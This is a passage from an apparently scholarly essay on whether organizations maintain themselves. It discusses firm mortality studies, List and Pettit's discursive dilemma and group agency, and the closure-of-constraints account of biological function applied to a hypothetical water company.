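| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.075 |
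| 20 | 184 | 68 | 73% | 0.063 |
| 40 | 68 | 9 | 88% | 0.056 |

The average hazard rate falls with age, although no firm has changed. Singh and Lumsden list such hidden differences between firms as a rival explanation for the liability of newness. They also note that Hannan still found the hazard rate falling with age after he tried to allow for these differences. This correction is difficult because it requires assumptions about differences that nobody has measured.

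### Airlines that changed their business

Kelly and Amburgey used data on 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985 to test whether core changes are dangerous. A federal board controlled prices and decided which airlines could enter or leave the industry until deregulation ended those controls in October 1978. The researchers therefore had a sudden change in conditions to study and a list of airlines that had filed regular reports with the government.

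Kelly and Amburgey looked for four kinds of core change. An airline that carried only passengers could add cargo, or an airline with several products could cut back to one. An airline could also buy or sell companies outside its main business. They recorded 89 such changes and 62 failures. They counted an airline as failed if it shut down or a new parent absorbed it, and leaving out the acquired airlines did not alter the results.

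None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on the risk of failure. Two estimates were positive and two negative. Large airlines were less likely to fail than small ones, but age made no clear difference.

Kelly and Amburgey had also expected deregulation to push airlines into changing. Instead, airlines became less likely to buy or sell other businesses, and how often they altered what they carried did not clearly change. Old airlines made some of these changes less often than young ones, as Hannan and Freeman had predicted. An airline that had made any of the four kinds of change before was more likely to make that kind again. Kelly and Amburgey call this momentum, and suggest that inertia can include repeating familiar changes as well as not changing.

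Their result is evidence against the 1984 prediction, but weaker evidence than it first appears. Only ten of the 89 changes were decisions to sell off other businesses, and the estimate for these suggested a higher risk of failure, though the margin of error was too wide to be sure. The study also left out some of the biggest changes of the period, such as the move from direct routes to hub networks.

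Kelly and Amburgey describe two earlier tests, one on voluntary organizations and one on savings and loan associations in California. Together with their own study, these tests examined 16 kinds of core change, 5 of which raised the risk of failure. Voluntary organizations were more likely to fail after changing their sponsor or the area they served, but not after changing their goals, which fits the March of Dimes. Hannan reports a later study of nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley, in which changing the basic terms of employment disrupted the firms and made them more likely to fail. Some core changes seem dangerous, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule. Firms that are already failing also have more reason to try something drastic, which may explain some of the apparent danger.

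*Why are firms rigid*, a study of hedge funds, offers some evidence about where inertia comes from. It found that younger funds outperformed older ones both before and after they launched a new fund. It concludes that internal politics, which affects the choice of projects, holds older firms back more than outside partners or the cost of carrying out a change. If this is true more widely, structural inertia overlaps with the simplest explanation of why organizations last, which is that their members are protecting themselves.

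### How long listed companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, measured survival on a much larger scale, using 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead in the year its reports stopped. A family firm that had been in business for fifty years before going public would therefore enter the data at age zero.

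About a quarter of the companies were already trading in 1950 or still trading in 2009, so their full lifespans are unknown. Leaving them out gives a half-life of about 7 years, which is too short because many of them lived long. Daepp and colleagues therefore used methods that count each of these companies as having lived at least as long as the data show, which give a half-life between 10.5 and 12 years. The simplest method divides the number of deaths by the total years all the companies lived, and gives a hazard rate of 0.058 a year. The comparable figure for the American agencies that Lewis studied was just under 0.04.

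They found that the hazard rate was roughly the same at every age and across business sectors. The main exception was the first few years on the market, when companies were safer, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors. An earlier study of West German businesses had found a similar period of safety after founding, while the starting capital lasted. American agencies are also comparatively safe when they are new, though for political reasons.

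A flat hazard rate is hard to reconcile with several theories. The rate should fall with age if companies steadily became better at surviving, or if they had very different risks from the start, as in the table above. It should rise if they became too rigid for a changing market. Two of these effects may be cancelling out, with individual companies becoming more fragile while the weakest drop out. The rate also may not be completely flat. To fit their data, Daepp and colleagues had to allow for a group of companies still alive at the end, and they suggest that more companies may survive to a great age than a constant rate implies.

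Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies faced a yearly hazard rate of 0.1, which means a half-life of about 7 years, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. With a half-life of ten years, nearly 98,000 would reach 100 and about 95 would reach 200. Small differences in yearly risk have large effects over a century, so the existence of a few hundred very old firms does not in itself need a special explanation. But neither rate could plausibly produce Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder that dates its founding to 578 and lasted until 2006. It must have faced a much lower risk than most companies for much of its life.

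### Mergers as deaths

Most of the companies that "died" in this study did not go bust. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1 per cent of the deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Another 15.2 per cent left the stock market, and 28 per cent fall under "other".

The definition of death therefore matters as much for companies as it did for government agencies. Nearly 6 per cent of listed companies disappeared each year, but only about half of one per cent went bankrupt or were liquidated. The rate of business failure must lie between the two, since the "other" category probably contains some failures, and owners sometimes sell a company because it is about to collapse.

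Daepp and colleagues point out that an acquired company often persists in some form inside its buyer. But it no longer maintains itself as a separate organization, much like a government agency merged into a ministry.

Mergers also provide some evidence about companies' goals. When directors recommend a good offer and shareholders accept it, they end the company's independence because this serves the owners better. This is close to the test described earlier, in which closing an organization would serve its goal better than keeping it open. A company that valued its own survival above everything else would refuse the offer. Some mergers are less clear, because some directors fight a bid until they lose and others agree because they will be paid well to leave. Even so, the number of mergers is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies always put their own survival first.

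### The claim that corporate lives are getting shorter

Business writers often claim that the average lifespan of a company has fallen from about 60 years to under 20, and Stross uses a similar figure in his argument about slow AI. These figures may measure how long companies stay in a stock index (a list of selected companies, usually the largest) rather than how long they exist.

If the compilers of a 500-company index replace 8 companies a year, the average stay is about 60 years. If they replace 25, it is 20 years. The average could therefore fall from 60 years to 20 without any company closing, because a company also loses its place when others outgrow it.

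*On the Mortality of Companies* shows how much a company's lifespan can differ from its time in a stock index. The paper compares the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, at its start in 1984 and in 2021. It identifies 53 companies that had disappeared from the index and records when each was founded and when it ended, counting takeovers and mergers as deaths. Their lifespans ranged from 13 years, for an oil company, to 259 years, for a brewery. The brewery was in the index for at most 37 of those years.

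The figures from Daepp and colleagues make "under 20 years" believable for one quantity, the average time a company stays on the stock market. If the hazard rate is constant, the average lifespan is 1 divided by that rate, so their half-lives imply an average of about 15 to 17 years. But that average covers the whole period from 1950 to 2009, and many of the companies ended in a merger. The study was not designed to detect a trend, and it does not support the idea that the average was once 60 years. When the researchers used only data from 1975 onwards, the half-life changed by less than two years.

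Large companies may nonetheless be losing their places in the leading indexes faster than they used to. That would be evidence about competition among them, but not much evidence about how long companies live.

### Do populations of firms evolve?

Hannan and Freeman presented their theory as Darwinian. In 2009 the philosophers of biology Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued that it is not, and that populations of organizations lack the properties needed to evolve. Dollimore (2013) explains their objection and replies to it in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*.

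Reydon and Scholz begin with how researchers define a population. Biologists usually treat a species as a connected group of organisms that breed with one another and share ancestors, so later members can look very different from earlier ones and still belong to it. Organizational ecologists instead group organizations by a shared form, such as restaurants with waiters. A completely new kind of restaurant falls outside the group by definition. The group can gain and lose members, but it cannot turn into something else, so it has not evolved.

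The theory also has no account of inheritance. In biology, the offspring of successful organisms tend to resemble their parents, which is how useful features spread. Hannan and Freeman's theory doesn't explain why the next restaurant to open should resemble a good one that closed after thirty years. Reydon and Scholz concluded that selection among organizations cannot explain where their diversity comes from.

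The philosopher John Lemos defended the Darwinian view of the theory in the same year. Scholz and Reydon answered in 2010 that a population defined by shared form does not allow for the variation among its members that evolution requires. Dollimore agrees with them about the definition and that the theory as it stands does not describe Darwinian evolution. But she thinks the theory is incomplete, and that they were wrong to conclude that organizational populations in general cannot evolve.

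She completes it with a distinction that the philosopher David Hull drew in 1988 between replicators, which get copied, and interactors, which succeed or fail in their surroundings. In biology, the usual examples are genes and organisms. In business, a restaurant could be the interactor, and its recipes and kitchen routines the replicators. A cook who leaves to open her own place takes them with her, so they can stay in use even if the first restaurant closes.

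This answers the claim that such populations could never evolve. To show that a particular population does evolve, researchers would have to trace how routines are copied and check that the copying is accurate enough for a useful routine to spread before people change it beyond recognition. Human organizations often copy each other poorly, although a company run by AI agents could pass on much of its procedure exactly.

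The sorting in the table does not depend on who is right. It requires only that firms differ in ways that affect their risk of failure, not that new firms copy old ones. But without copying, sorting is limited to the kinds of firm that founders happen to create. If firms do copy earlier ones, small improvements could build up over generations, and firms might end up very well equipped to survive without anyone having designed the whole arrangement.

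### Explaining survival without aims

Old banks could hold larger reserves than young ones even if no bank ever changed its policy. Suppose some founders were more cautious than others and set reserve rules that later managers never changed. The banks with small reserves would fail more often, and after fifty years most of the remaining banks would have large ones. We would see the same pattern if banks became more cautious with age or acted to ensure their survival. But under selection alone, large reserves help to explain why those banks are still open, even if nobody has ever held them for that purpose.

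Such a bank maintains itself in the weak sense. The 31 firms that reached the age of 100 by luck do not maintain themselves even in this sense, because nothing they did made them more likely to last than the firms that closed. Selection can therefore explain why a feature is common among old firms without assuming that any firm has an aim.

Selection can't explain why a particular bank, faced with closure, hires lobbyists and asks the government for a loan. For that, we need to know who made the decision and what they hoped to gain. An explanation by selection also doesn't show that firms have no aims. If banks whose directors fight for them are less likely to close, selection will make such banks more common. That would explain why so many of the remaining banks resist closure, but not whether the aim of surviving belonged to the directors or to the bank.

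## How a group can decide what none of its members believes, from 1979

If a bank fights closure, survival might be the bank's own aim as well as its directors'. In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that companies can have intentions of their own. He located these intentions in what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which has two parts. An organization chart shows who reports to whom and who may decide what. Recognition rules, usually part of company policy, determine which decisions count as the company's.

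French's example was three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Each reads reports from junior staff, and each may have private reasons for voting yes, such as hoping for promotion or wanting the meeting to end. French held that if the right people vote in the right way, and the decision fits established policy, the company has joined the cartel for its own reasons, which are those in the policy.

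Critics objected that real companies often don't decide things in the way the chart shows. A more basic difficulty is that the policy may just be what earlier executives agreed on, in which case "the company's reasons" are really those executives' reasons. To show that a group has a view of its own, we need a case in which the group's view differs from its members' views. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) analysed such cases in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and proved that groups cannot always avoid them.

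### Three directors and a printing press

Suppose the printing company has three directors, Ann, Bill and Carol, who must decide whether to buy a new press. They agree that the company should buy it if and only if the press is reliable and there will be enough orders to pay for it. Ann believes both conditions are met. Bill expects enough orders but thinks the press will keep breaking down. Carol thinks the press is reliable but doesn't expect enough orders.

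| | Enough orders? | Reliable press? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The majority accepts both conditions for buying the press but refuses to buy it.

Under a conclusion-based rule, the directors vote only on the purchase, and the company doesn't buy the press. Under a premise-based rule, they vote separately on the orders and on the press's reliability, and those two results determine the decision. The company then buys the press, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

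Legal scholars noticed this pattern in the 1980s in courts with several judges. In the example List and Pettit borrow from them, a defendant is liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it, and the judges split exactly as Ann, Bill and Carol do. The general problem is called the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons its way to a decision.

With three premises, a group can even adopt a decision that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine a company whose worker-owners are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts the danger, another doubts the guard, and the third can't afford the loss, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so under a premise-based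 rule the group approves it.

A group can also refuse something that most of its members support. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three think he should have a retrial, but a court that votes on each ground separately will deny him one, because a majority rejects each ground.

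Many groups have a reason to choose a rule that can do this, because they have to justify their decisions to somebody else, as a promotions committee or a public agency does. If the printing company's directors vote only on the purchase and turn it down, the bank may ask why. They can't cite a lack of orders or an unreliable press, because most of them expect enough orders and most think the press is reliable. The premise-based rule always gives them reasons that a majority accepts.

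### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that no rule can do everything we might reasonably ask of it, so replacing majority voting with another rule would not fully solve the problem.

They set three conditions on how the rule treats votes. It must work for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete (universal domain). It must treat members alike, so the result stays the same if Ann and Bill swap opinions (anonymity). And it must treat questions alike, so that if exactly the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or rejects both (systematicity).

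They also set three conditions on the group's judgments. For every statement on the agenda, the group must accept either the statement or its negation. It must never accept both, and it must accept any statement on the agenda that follows from others it has accepted. The theorem is that no rule meets all six conditions if the group has at least two members and the agenda includes two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

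The printing company's board is enough to show why. Consider these three statements:

- There will be enough orders.
- The press is reliable.
- At least one of those two statements is false.

Each statement has exactly two supporters. Because the rule treats members alike, its result can depend only on how many of them support a statement. Because it also treats questions alike, the board must accept all three statements or reject all three. If the board accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it rejects the claim that at least one of the first two is false, so it must accept that both are true. That includes the statement that there will be enough orders, which it has also rejected.

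The same proof works for a larger board with an odd number of members. We add directors in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who accepts neither, and the three statements still have equal support. If the number is even, half the directors can think both claims are true while the other half deny it, and the rule must then accept both positions or neither. The proof doesn't assume that a majority is enough to carry a vote, so a rule that requires two-thirds fails as well.

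In the printing company's case, any complete and consistent set of answers must overrule the majority on the orders, the press or the purchase. The premise-based rule overrules it on the purchase, which means giving up equal treatment of the questions. The group must then agree which questions come first, and List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Whoever draws up the agenda can therefore change the outcome.

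Other groups stop treating members alike and let a few people resolve contradictions. List and Pettit think many companies implicitly give their directors this authority, though shareholders can revolt. A group can also leave some questions undecided. With three questions on the agenda, it can guarantee consistency by accepting only statements that more than two-thirds of its members support. On a board of three, all members would have to agree, so Ann, Bill and Carol would have no collective view on the orders, the press or the purchase.

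The remaining option is to rely on members having similar patterns of opinion. Suppose that an odd number of directors can sit in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. Majority voting then gives consistent answers, which are those of the director in the middle. Discussion may bring a board closer to this arrangement, but no such order exists for Ann, Bill and Carol. The theorem shows that every rule that meets the conditions fails for some combination of views, but not how often real boards hold such views. A board of like-minded people might go for decades without meeting the problem.

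### How far this goes beyond members' intent

When directors settle on the average of what each wants to spend, we can still work out the figure from their views on spending. We can't do that in the discursive dilemma, where the directors' views on a decision don't determine what the company decides.

On a second, hypothetical board, Ann accepts both premises and Bill and Carol accept neither. Ann still favours the purchase and the others still oppose it, but under the premise-based rule this company doesn't buy the press, whereas the original one does. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) makes the general point that members' attitudes, taken together, may determine the group's attitudes even though the group's view on one question does not depend only on members' views on that question.

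The gap between a group's judgment and its members' judgments is real but limited. If we know what every director thinks about the orders and the press, we can still predict the purchase with certainty. The dilemma also concerns single decisions, whereas the strong sense of "beyond any member's intent" requires the organization to have its own aims and pursue them over time.

Another of List and Pettit's examples comes closer to that. A political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend less on everything else. If it has ruled out borrowing, its earlier votes commit it to spending less, even if most members now oppose doing so. The party must then either overrule those members or go back on something it has already announced.

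If the votes are ten years apart and the membership has changed completely, members who want their party to be consistent may carry out a policy that none of them chose. That is some evidence for the strong sense, but the policy lasts only while current members treat the old votes as binding, which they might do because they agree with those decisions or because they fear looking unreliable.

### Members who can change the rules or vote tactically

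One objection is that the members chose the procedure and can choose another. If Bill and Carol dislike the purchase, they can propose a direct vote on it and win. On this view, a group has a mind of its own only as long as its members allow it.

List accepts that people can be responsible for what a group does because they designed it, authorized its actions or carried them out. But he argues that contributing to a group's action does not automatically make it the contributor's own. This reply is more convincing when members cannot easily change the group's rules. Three directors can change their voting rule in a minute, but a loan officer in a large bank works under rules written before she joined by people she never met, and several departments would have to agree to change them. Organizations with high structural inertia are therefore better candidates for group agency than small boards,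 although someone can usually change their rules too.

A more damaging objection, from Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), is that members don't always vote for what they believe. Suppose Bill guesses how Ann and Carol will vote. He expects enough orders, but he cares more about stopping the purchase, so he votes that there won't be enough. That premise now fails two to one, and the company doesn't buy the press. The minutes record that the board expects too few orders, which only Carol believes.

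If we treat the company as an agent, we'll conclude that it is pessimistic about orders, and we may wrongly expect it to cut its sales staff. To understand what happened, we need to know what Bill wanted. As Moen puts it, individuals' preferences then determine the group's attitudes, and the procedure meant to correct the group's reasoning becomes irrelevant. Changing the procedure won't reliably solve this, because standard results in voting theory imply that no collective procedure can always make honesty the best strategy.

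Bill's tactic also makes the company do what most of its directors want, which removes the feature that made the case interesting. But to use it, he needs to know roughly how the others will vote and what depends on the answer. In a large firm, the sales department might forecast the orders while engineers test the press, without either knowing the other's results. That makes it harder for them to steer the decision, though a sales manager who wants a new press can still produce an optimistic forecast. How often people slant their answers this way is an empirical question, and it matters more to the argument about group agency than to the theorem.

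Even if members vote honestly, the results may not show that group agency is irreducible to the agency of individuals. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that they don't. On his reconstruction, List and Pettit's argument also needs an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. He seems right about irreducibility in the case of the printing company, since three sets of beliefs and a voting rule explain everything it did.

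### Real agents or a useful description

Saying that a company believes something might also be just a convenient way of talking, like saying that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts something as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. Many companies pass that test, but so might things that we would hesitate to say have real beliefs.

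List requires more than this. For him, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Successful prediction is evidence that something meets these conditions, but doesn't make it an agent. He then argues that if our best explanation of a thing's behaviour requires beliefs and goals, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them, just as we believe in gravity because physics requires it. Economists explain firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations explain states as rational players. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent doesn't help explain their behaviour, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

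The disagreement is over whether explaining firms requires group beliefs and goals. Moen (2023) asks, on grounds of parsimony, whether group agency is a mere fiction. A rival printer who doesn't know how the directors think would do well to predict the company's behaviour from its policies and past decisions. Group beliefs are therefore useful to the rival, but someone with access to the boardroom could manage without them. The case that group agency is real is stronger for an organization so large that nobody could trace its decisions through thousands of employees, but even there the difficulty might only reflect the limits of our knowledge.

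### Group agents as a kind of AI

List suggests that we can see group agents as a special case of AI, with hardware that is social instead of electronic. He relies on the view, common among philosophers of mind, that agency depends on how a system's parts work together and not on what they are made of. Three clerks with paper ballots could carry out the premise-based rule, and so could a computer.

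He also points out that people make up a group agent, which can't act unless some of them do, whereas they typically only design and operate an AI system. The discursive dilemma matters for companies because people are tempted to think that a company's beliefs are just its members' beliefs added up. They are less tempted to think this about a driverless car and its engineers. The difference between group agents and AI systems becomes less clear when AI agents take over the members' work.

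List's main interest in the comparison is responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks AI systems could leave similar gaps in responsibility. He proposes that regulators let powerful organizations operate in high-stakes settings only if the organizations can make moral judgments and answer for what they do. Autonomous AI systems would have to meet the same standard, or have legal representatives who take on full responsibility for them.

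*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, rejects the corporate half of the comparison. He argues that if members control a group's attitudes through their votes, they are responsible for what it does. This argument fits Bill's tactical vote much better than it fits the ferry company, where the inquiry found sloppiness at every level and no sign that anyone had steered the company towards it.

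### Consistency and survival

None of List's three conditions for agency involves survival. A robot that assembles furniture might meet all three with no goal beyond finishing a chair, and a commission of inquiry needs no goal beyond producing its report.

The voting rules don't favour survival either. Suppose a charity must close if its task is finished and another charity could make better use of its money. If its three trustees divide as Ann, Bill and Carol did, the premise-based rule closes the charity, although two of them want to keep it open. Now suppose it must close if either condition holds. One trustee thinks only the first holds, another thinks only the second does, and the third thinks neither does. Two of the three believe the charity should close, but a majority rejects each condition, so the same rule keeps it open.

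Someone who saw the charity stay open might easily conclude that it was trying to survive, when its trustees had only followed a rule about how to count votes. Instrumental convergence supports the strong sense only if the organization itself has a goal that survival serves. List and Pettit explain how it could have one even if most of its members did not. We would have to find out from an actual firm's behaviour whether it has such a goal, after allowing for directors who vote as Bill did.

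## Whether a firm maintains itself as an organism does, from 2009

Self-maintenance and the ability to form judgments can occur separately. A commission of inquiry can form judgments and act on them while doing nothing to stay in existence, and a bacterium keeps itself alive although few people think it forms judgments. Philosophers of biology have tried to define self-maintenance in a way that fits the bacterium, without mentioning beliefs or wishes, and we can ask whether a firm meets their definition.

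By a loose definition, a thing maintains itself if its own activity helps keep it in existence. Even a candle flame meets this definition, because its heat vaporizes the wax it burns and makes the surrounding air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen. If firms maintain themselves only in the way flames do, comparing them with living things tells us very little.

### Why the heart's function is to pump

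A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but we normally call only the pumping its function. Some philosophers explain this by history, saying that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and breed. Others look only at what the heart now contributes to something the body can do. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) criticise both views in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. They argue that a purely historical explanation leaves out what the heart does now, and that explanations based on present contributions count too many effects as functions because they have no principled way to pick out the ones that matter.

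Their own account relies on a loop between the part and the whole. A part has a function if it meets three conditions:

- The part helps to maintain the organization of the system it belongs to.
- That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
- The system produces several distinct parts, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the body's cells and takes waste away. The body grew the heart and keeps it alive, and the body also has lungs and kidneys that do other work. So the heart exists partly because it pumps, since if it stopped, the body would die and could no longer maintain it.

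Oxygen fails the second condition, because an animal needs it but doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful rather than functional. The flame fails the third condition, because in their view all its ingredients form a single pattern that makes only one contribution. A part can have a function without being indispensable. Blind people survive, for example, but they must find other ways to do what sight would have done.

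This account doesn't require a history of selection. The parts of a company founded last year could have functions if they already maintained one another. A very old company could have survived by luck, without its parts having functions.

### Closure of constraints

Most of the material in a living cell is constantly changing, so it isn't obvious what the cell maintains. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, answer by separating processes from constraints. A process is a change, such as a chemical reaction. Something is a constraint on a process over a given period if it makes the process go differently and the features that make this difference stay the same throughout the period.

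An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a reaction. It binds to the chemicals involved and then lets them go, returning to its original state, so it is a constraint on that reaction. Over longer periods enzymes break down and the cell has to make more. Structures called ribosomes assemble the new ones by following instructions in messenger RNA, and this doesn't use up either the ribosomes or the instructions. Enzymes therefore depend on ribosomes, which also need replacing and which the cell builds using enzymes.

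This is a small part of what Montévil and Mossio call closure of constraints. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends directly on another in the set and also helps to produce or maintain another. The set must also not be divisible into two that each meet these conditions separately. "Directly" means that no later step in the same repair or production intervenes. An enzyme's final shape, for example, depends directly on the proteins that help to finish it and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, which is used at an earlier step.

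In this theory, a system has closure if the structures that channel the flow of matter and energy through it depend on one another for their upkeep. The system need not be self-sufficient, since even an organism constantly takes in food and energy.

### Who maintains the pump

Suppose a water company takes water from a river, pumps it to a town and charges households for it. Water, electricity and money flow through the company, and its equipment and departments channel them.

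| Part | What it does | Why it needs renewing | What renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | Move river water to homes | Bearings wear out | Maintenance crew |
| Maintenance crew | Turns spare parts into working pumps | Fitters retire or resign | Recruitment and payroll |
| Payroll | Turns company money into wages | Clerks leave and staff records go out of date | Recruitment and accounts |
| Billing | Turns meter readings into income | Clerks leave | Recruitment and payroll |
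| Recruitment | Turns applicants into employees | Recruiters leave | Payroll and the remaining recruiters |
| Accounts | Divides income among the departments | Accountants leave | Recruitment and payroll |

The pump does not maintain itself, and it will seize up if nobody replaces a worn bearing. The crew that replaces the bearing comes back the next week because payroll pays them. Payroll can pay out only what billing has brought in, and households will not keep paying for water that never arrives, so the pump helps to keep the crew that repairs it.

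These processes run at very different speeds. Water passes through the pump in about a second, a repair takes a day, and replacing a fitter may take three months. The pump still counts as a constraint on the water because it hardly wears in one second, although it wears a good deal in five years. Montévil and Mossio expect closure to combine fast and slow processes in this way.

A fountain in front of the head office is outside the loop because no other part of the company depends on it, even though the crew may repair it. A lobbying department is inside the loop if it helps keep the company in business, even if it campaigns for weaker rules on clean water. Burelli asks in *What's Wrong with Dysfunctional Institutions?* whether an institution that fails in its function is bad in the way a knife that doesn't cut is bad. The organizational account is of only limited help here, because a water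 company could work perfectly by the account's standard and still be slowly poisoning the town.

The pump, crew and offices appear to form a loop that does what none of them can do alone. A dormant company has no such loop. This is self-perpetuation in the weak sense, because nobody has to intend the result.

The theory's supporters would probably reject this conclusion. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that ecosystems might have closure but consider it "highly unlikely" outside the living world. The example of the water company's employees supports their doubt.

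### Fitters who eat and sleep at home

An animal builds its own heart out of food, but the water company hires adults whom parents and teachers spent about twenty years raising. These employees eat, sleep and recover from illness at home, and they can leave to repair pumps for another company.

Montévil and Mossio discuss a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but the cooks depend on the hunters only indirectly, since other steps come between the hunt and a well-fed cook. Montévil and Mossio tentatively conclude that such a group lacks the closure of an organism. Payroll similarly maintains a fitter only indirectly, since he still has to buy food, cook it and eat it after he is paid. By this reasoning, the company also lacks closure.

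But a pump needs a trained person in the job, not any particular fitter, and the company itself takes the last steps in providing that person. A recruiter signs the contract, and the older fitters show the newcomer which valves stick. The crew depends directly on recruitment and training if "the crew" means a set of filled posts, but on its members' households if it means a set of living people. Both descriptions are accurate, and the theory does not determine which to use. The first description is closer to Max Weber's picture of officials taking over existing posts.

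### The reply that organisms need their surroundings too

The company also depends on the state. Contract law lets it collect unpaid bills, and property law stops people from taking its pumps. Its taxes help fund the courts, but the courts would still exist if it closed.

One reply is that organisms also depend on surroundings they don't make, such as oxygen for land animals and the sea for fish. Montévil and Mossio say that a system always has closure relative to some outside conditions, which can include constraints it does nothing to maintain. This is a good answer to the objection about law, and it works equally well for the river and the electricity supply.

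It is less convincing for the workers. The company's parts channel the river and the electricity, and the law is a background condition for the whole company. But the fitters do the maintaining themselves, and they arrive almost fully formed, whereas an organism mostly builds its working parts from raw materials it takes in.

Even organisms don't make everything they use. A hermit crab lives in a shell made by a snail and has to look for a bigger one when it grows. We still say the crab maintains itself, because it makes its own muscles, gut and nerves. A company that gets its whole staff from outside differs from the crab in degree, but the difference is large, as if the crab had to borrow its muscles too.

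Montévil and Mossio suggest a way to measure such differences for living things that depend on each other. We choose a small volume inside one cell, enlarge it in steps, and count how many dependencies each step adds. The number added rises until the volume includes the whole cell and then drops sharply, which marks the cell's boundary. A similar count for the water company would probably show a much less distinct boundary, because each employee has a household outside the company with many dependencies of its own.

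### Where the company ends

Suppose the company dismisses its crew and hires a contractor, which employs the same fitters to do the same repairs. The crew now legally belongs to another organization. But the pumps still bring in the money that pays the fitters, and the fitters still repair the pumps, so the loop now includes two legal persons.

Montévil and Mossio say we should ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that we know of. This rule might settle where such a system ends. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but they belong to a larger set, so only the whole body has closure. Under the same rule, the water company may be only a part of a larger system, like an organ. The company needs households for workers and income, and the households need its water. If we keep following such connections, we soon reach the whole town and then much of the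 economy.

The requirement of direct dependence is supposed to stop this spread, but it also excludes the fitters if we think of them as living people. Without it, the grocer who sells them food has a claim to be part of the water company, especially if he uses its water. Critics have found the same dilemma inside cells. Some enzymes become active only when a chemical from outside the cell binds to them. Under the strict rule, such an enzyme might, oddly, count as merely useful to the cell rather than part of it, while a looser rule could include parts of the cell's surroundings in the cell.

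Supporters of the theory also move the system's boundary when they need to. An animal's reproductive organs do little to keep that animal alive, so by the three conditions they seem to have no function. Mossio and colleagues suggest that they have a function in a larger system made up of successive generations, and *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) later took up the case. This may be right for animals, but if we can enlarge the system whenever a part doesn't fit, we could also add the households to the company and remove the difficulty about workers.

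Another objection is that the number of constraints depends on how we describe the system. Critics argue that even a candle flame has closure if we describe it in more detail, for instance by treating the hot zone and the rising air as separate structures. The heat makes the air rise, and the moving air brings the oxygen that keeps the zone hot, so each maintains the other. *Against Organizational Functions* (Garson, 2017) makes the related objection that the theory finds functions in too many things. A firm is even easier to redescribe than a flame. A manager might divide the water company into six departments and an auditor into forty cost centres, while an economist might treat it as a single unit.

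The philosopher Marcel Weber offers a partial answer in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, a reply to John Searle, who held that functions exist only because people value life and survival. Weber argues that a claim about function relates four things: a part, its activity, a type of system and a goal state such as survival. Once we specify all four, the claim is true or false whatever we value. We can therefore test whether paying wages keeps this legal company in business, most simply by seeing what happens when the wages stop.

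This answer seems right, but it leaves the choice of system to us. Biologists looking at a dog nearly always choose the same system, but a lawyer, an engineer and an economist looking at a water company may choose three different ones. Each can then make true statements about what its parts do.

### Why people keep an institution going

In *The functions of institutions* (2019), Hindriks and Guala explain why institutions persist without appealing to a closed loop. They treat an institution as a set of rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do too. Its function, in the causal sense, is to produce the benefits of cooperation that explain why it exists and persists. For example, two drivers who often meet at a crossroads both do better if they obey a traffic light, since they avoid crashes and neither always has to wait. Neither would gain by ignoring the light while the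 other obeys it.

This explanation still holds when workers can leave. The fitter stays because the job is better than his alternatives, and the households pay because they want water. The explanation doesn't depend on who raised the fitter or where he eats.

It also allows an institution's actual function to differ from its official purpose. A university might survive because its degrees help employers identify able applicants, even if its official purpose is to produce knowledge and its professors care mostly about prestige. Hindriks and Guala use a separate term, teleological function, for the values an institution secures or ought to secure.

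Their account covers universities, but also money and marriage. Money and marriage persist because people benefit from keeping them going, yet money is not an individual that maintains itself. The account can therefore explain why the water company persists without showing that the company is a single self-maintaining thing. The best argument that it is one is still the loop of posts, equipment and procedures, which the company does much to renew, although it depends on households to renew the people.

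### Renting AI models to do the work

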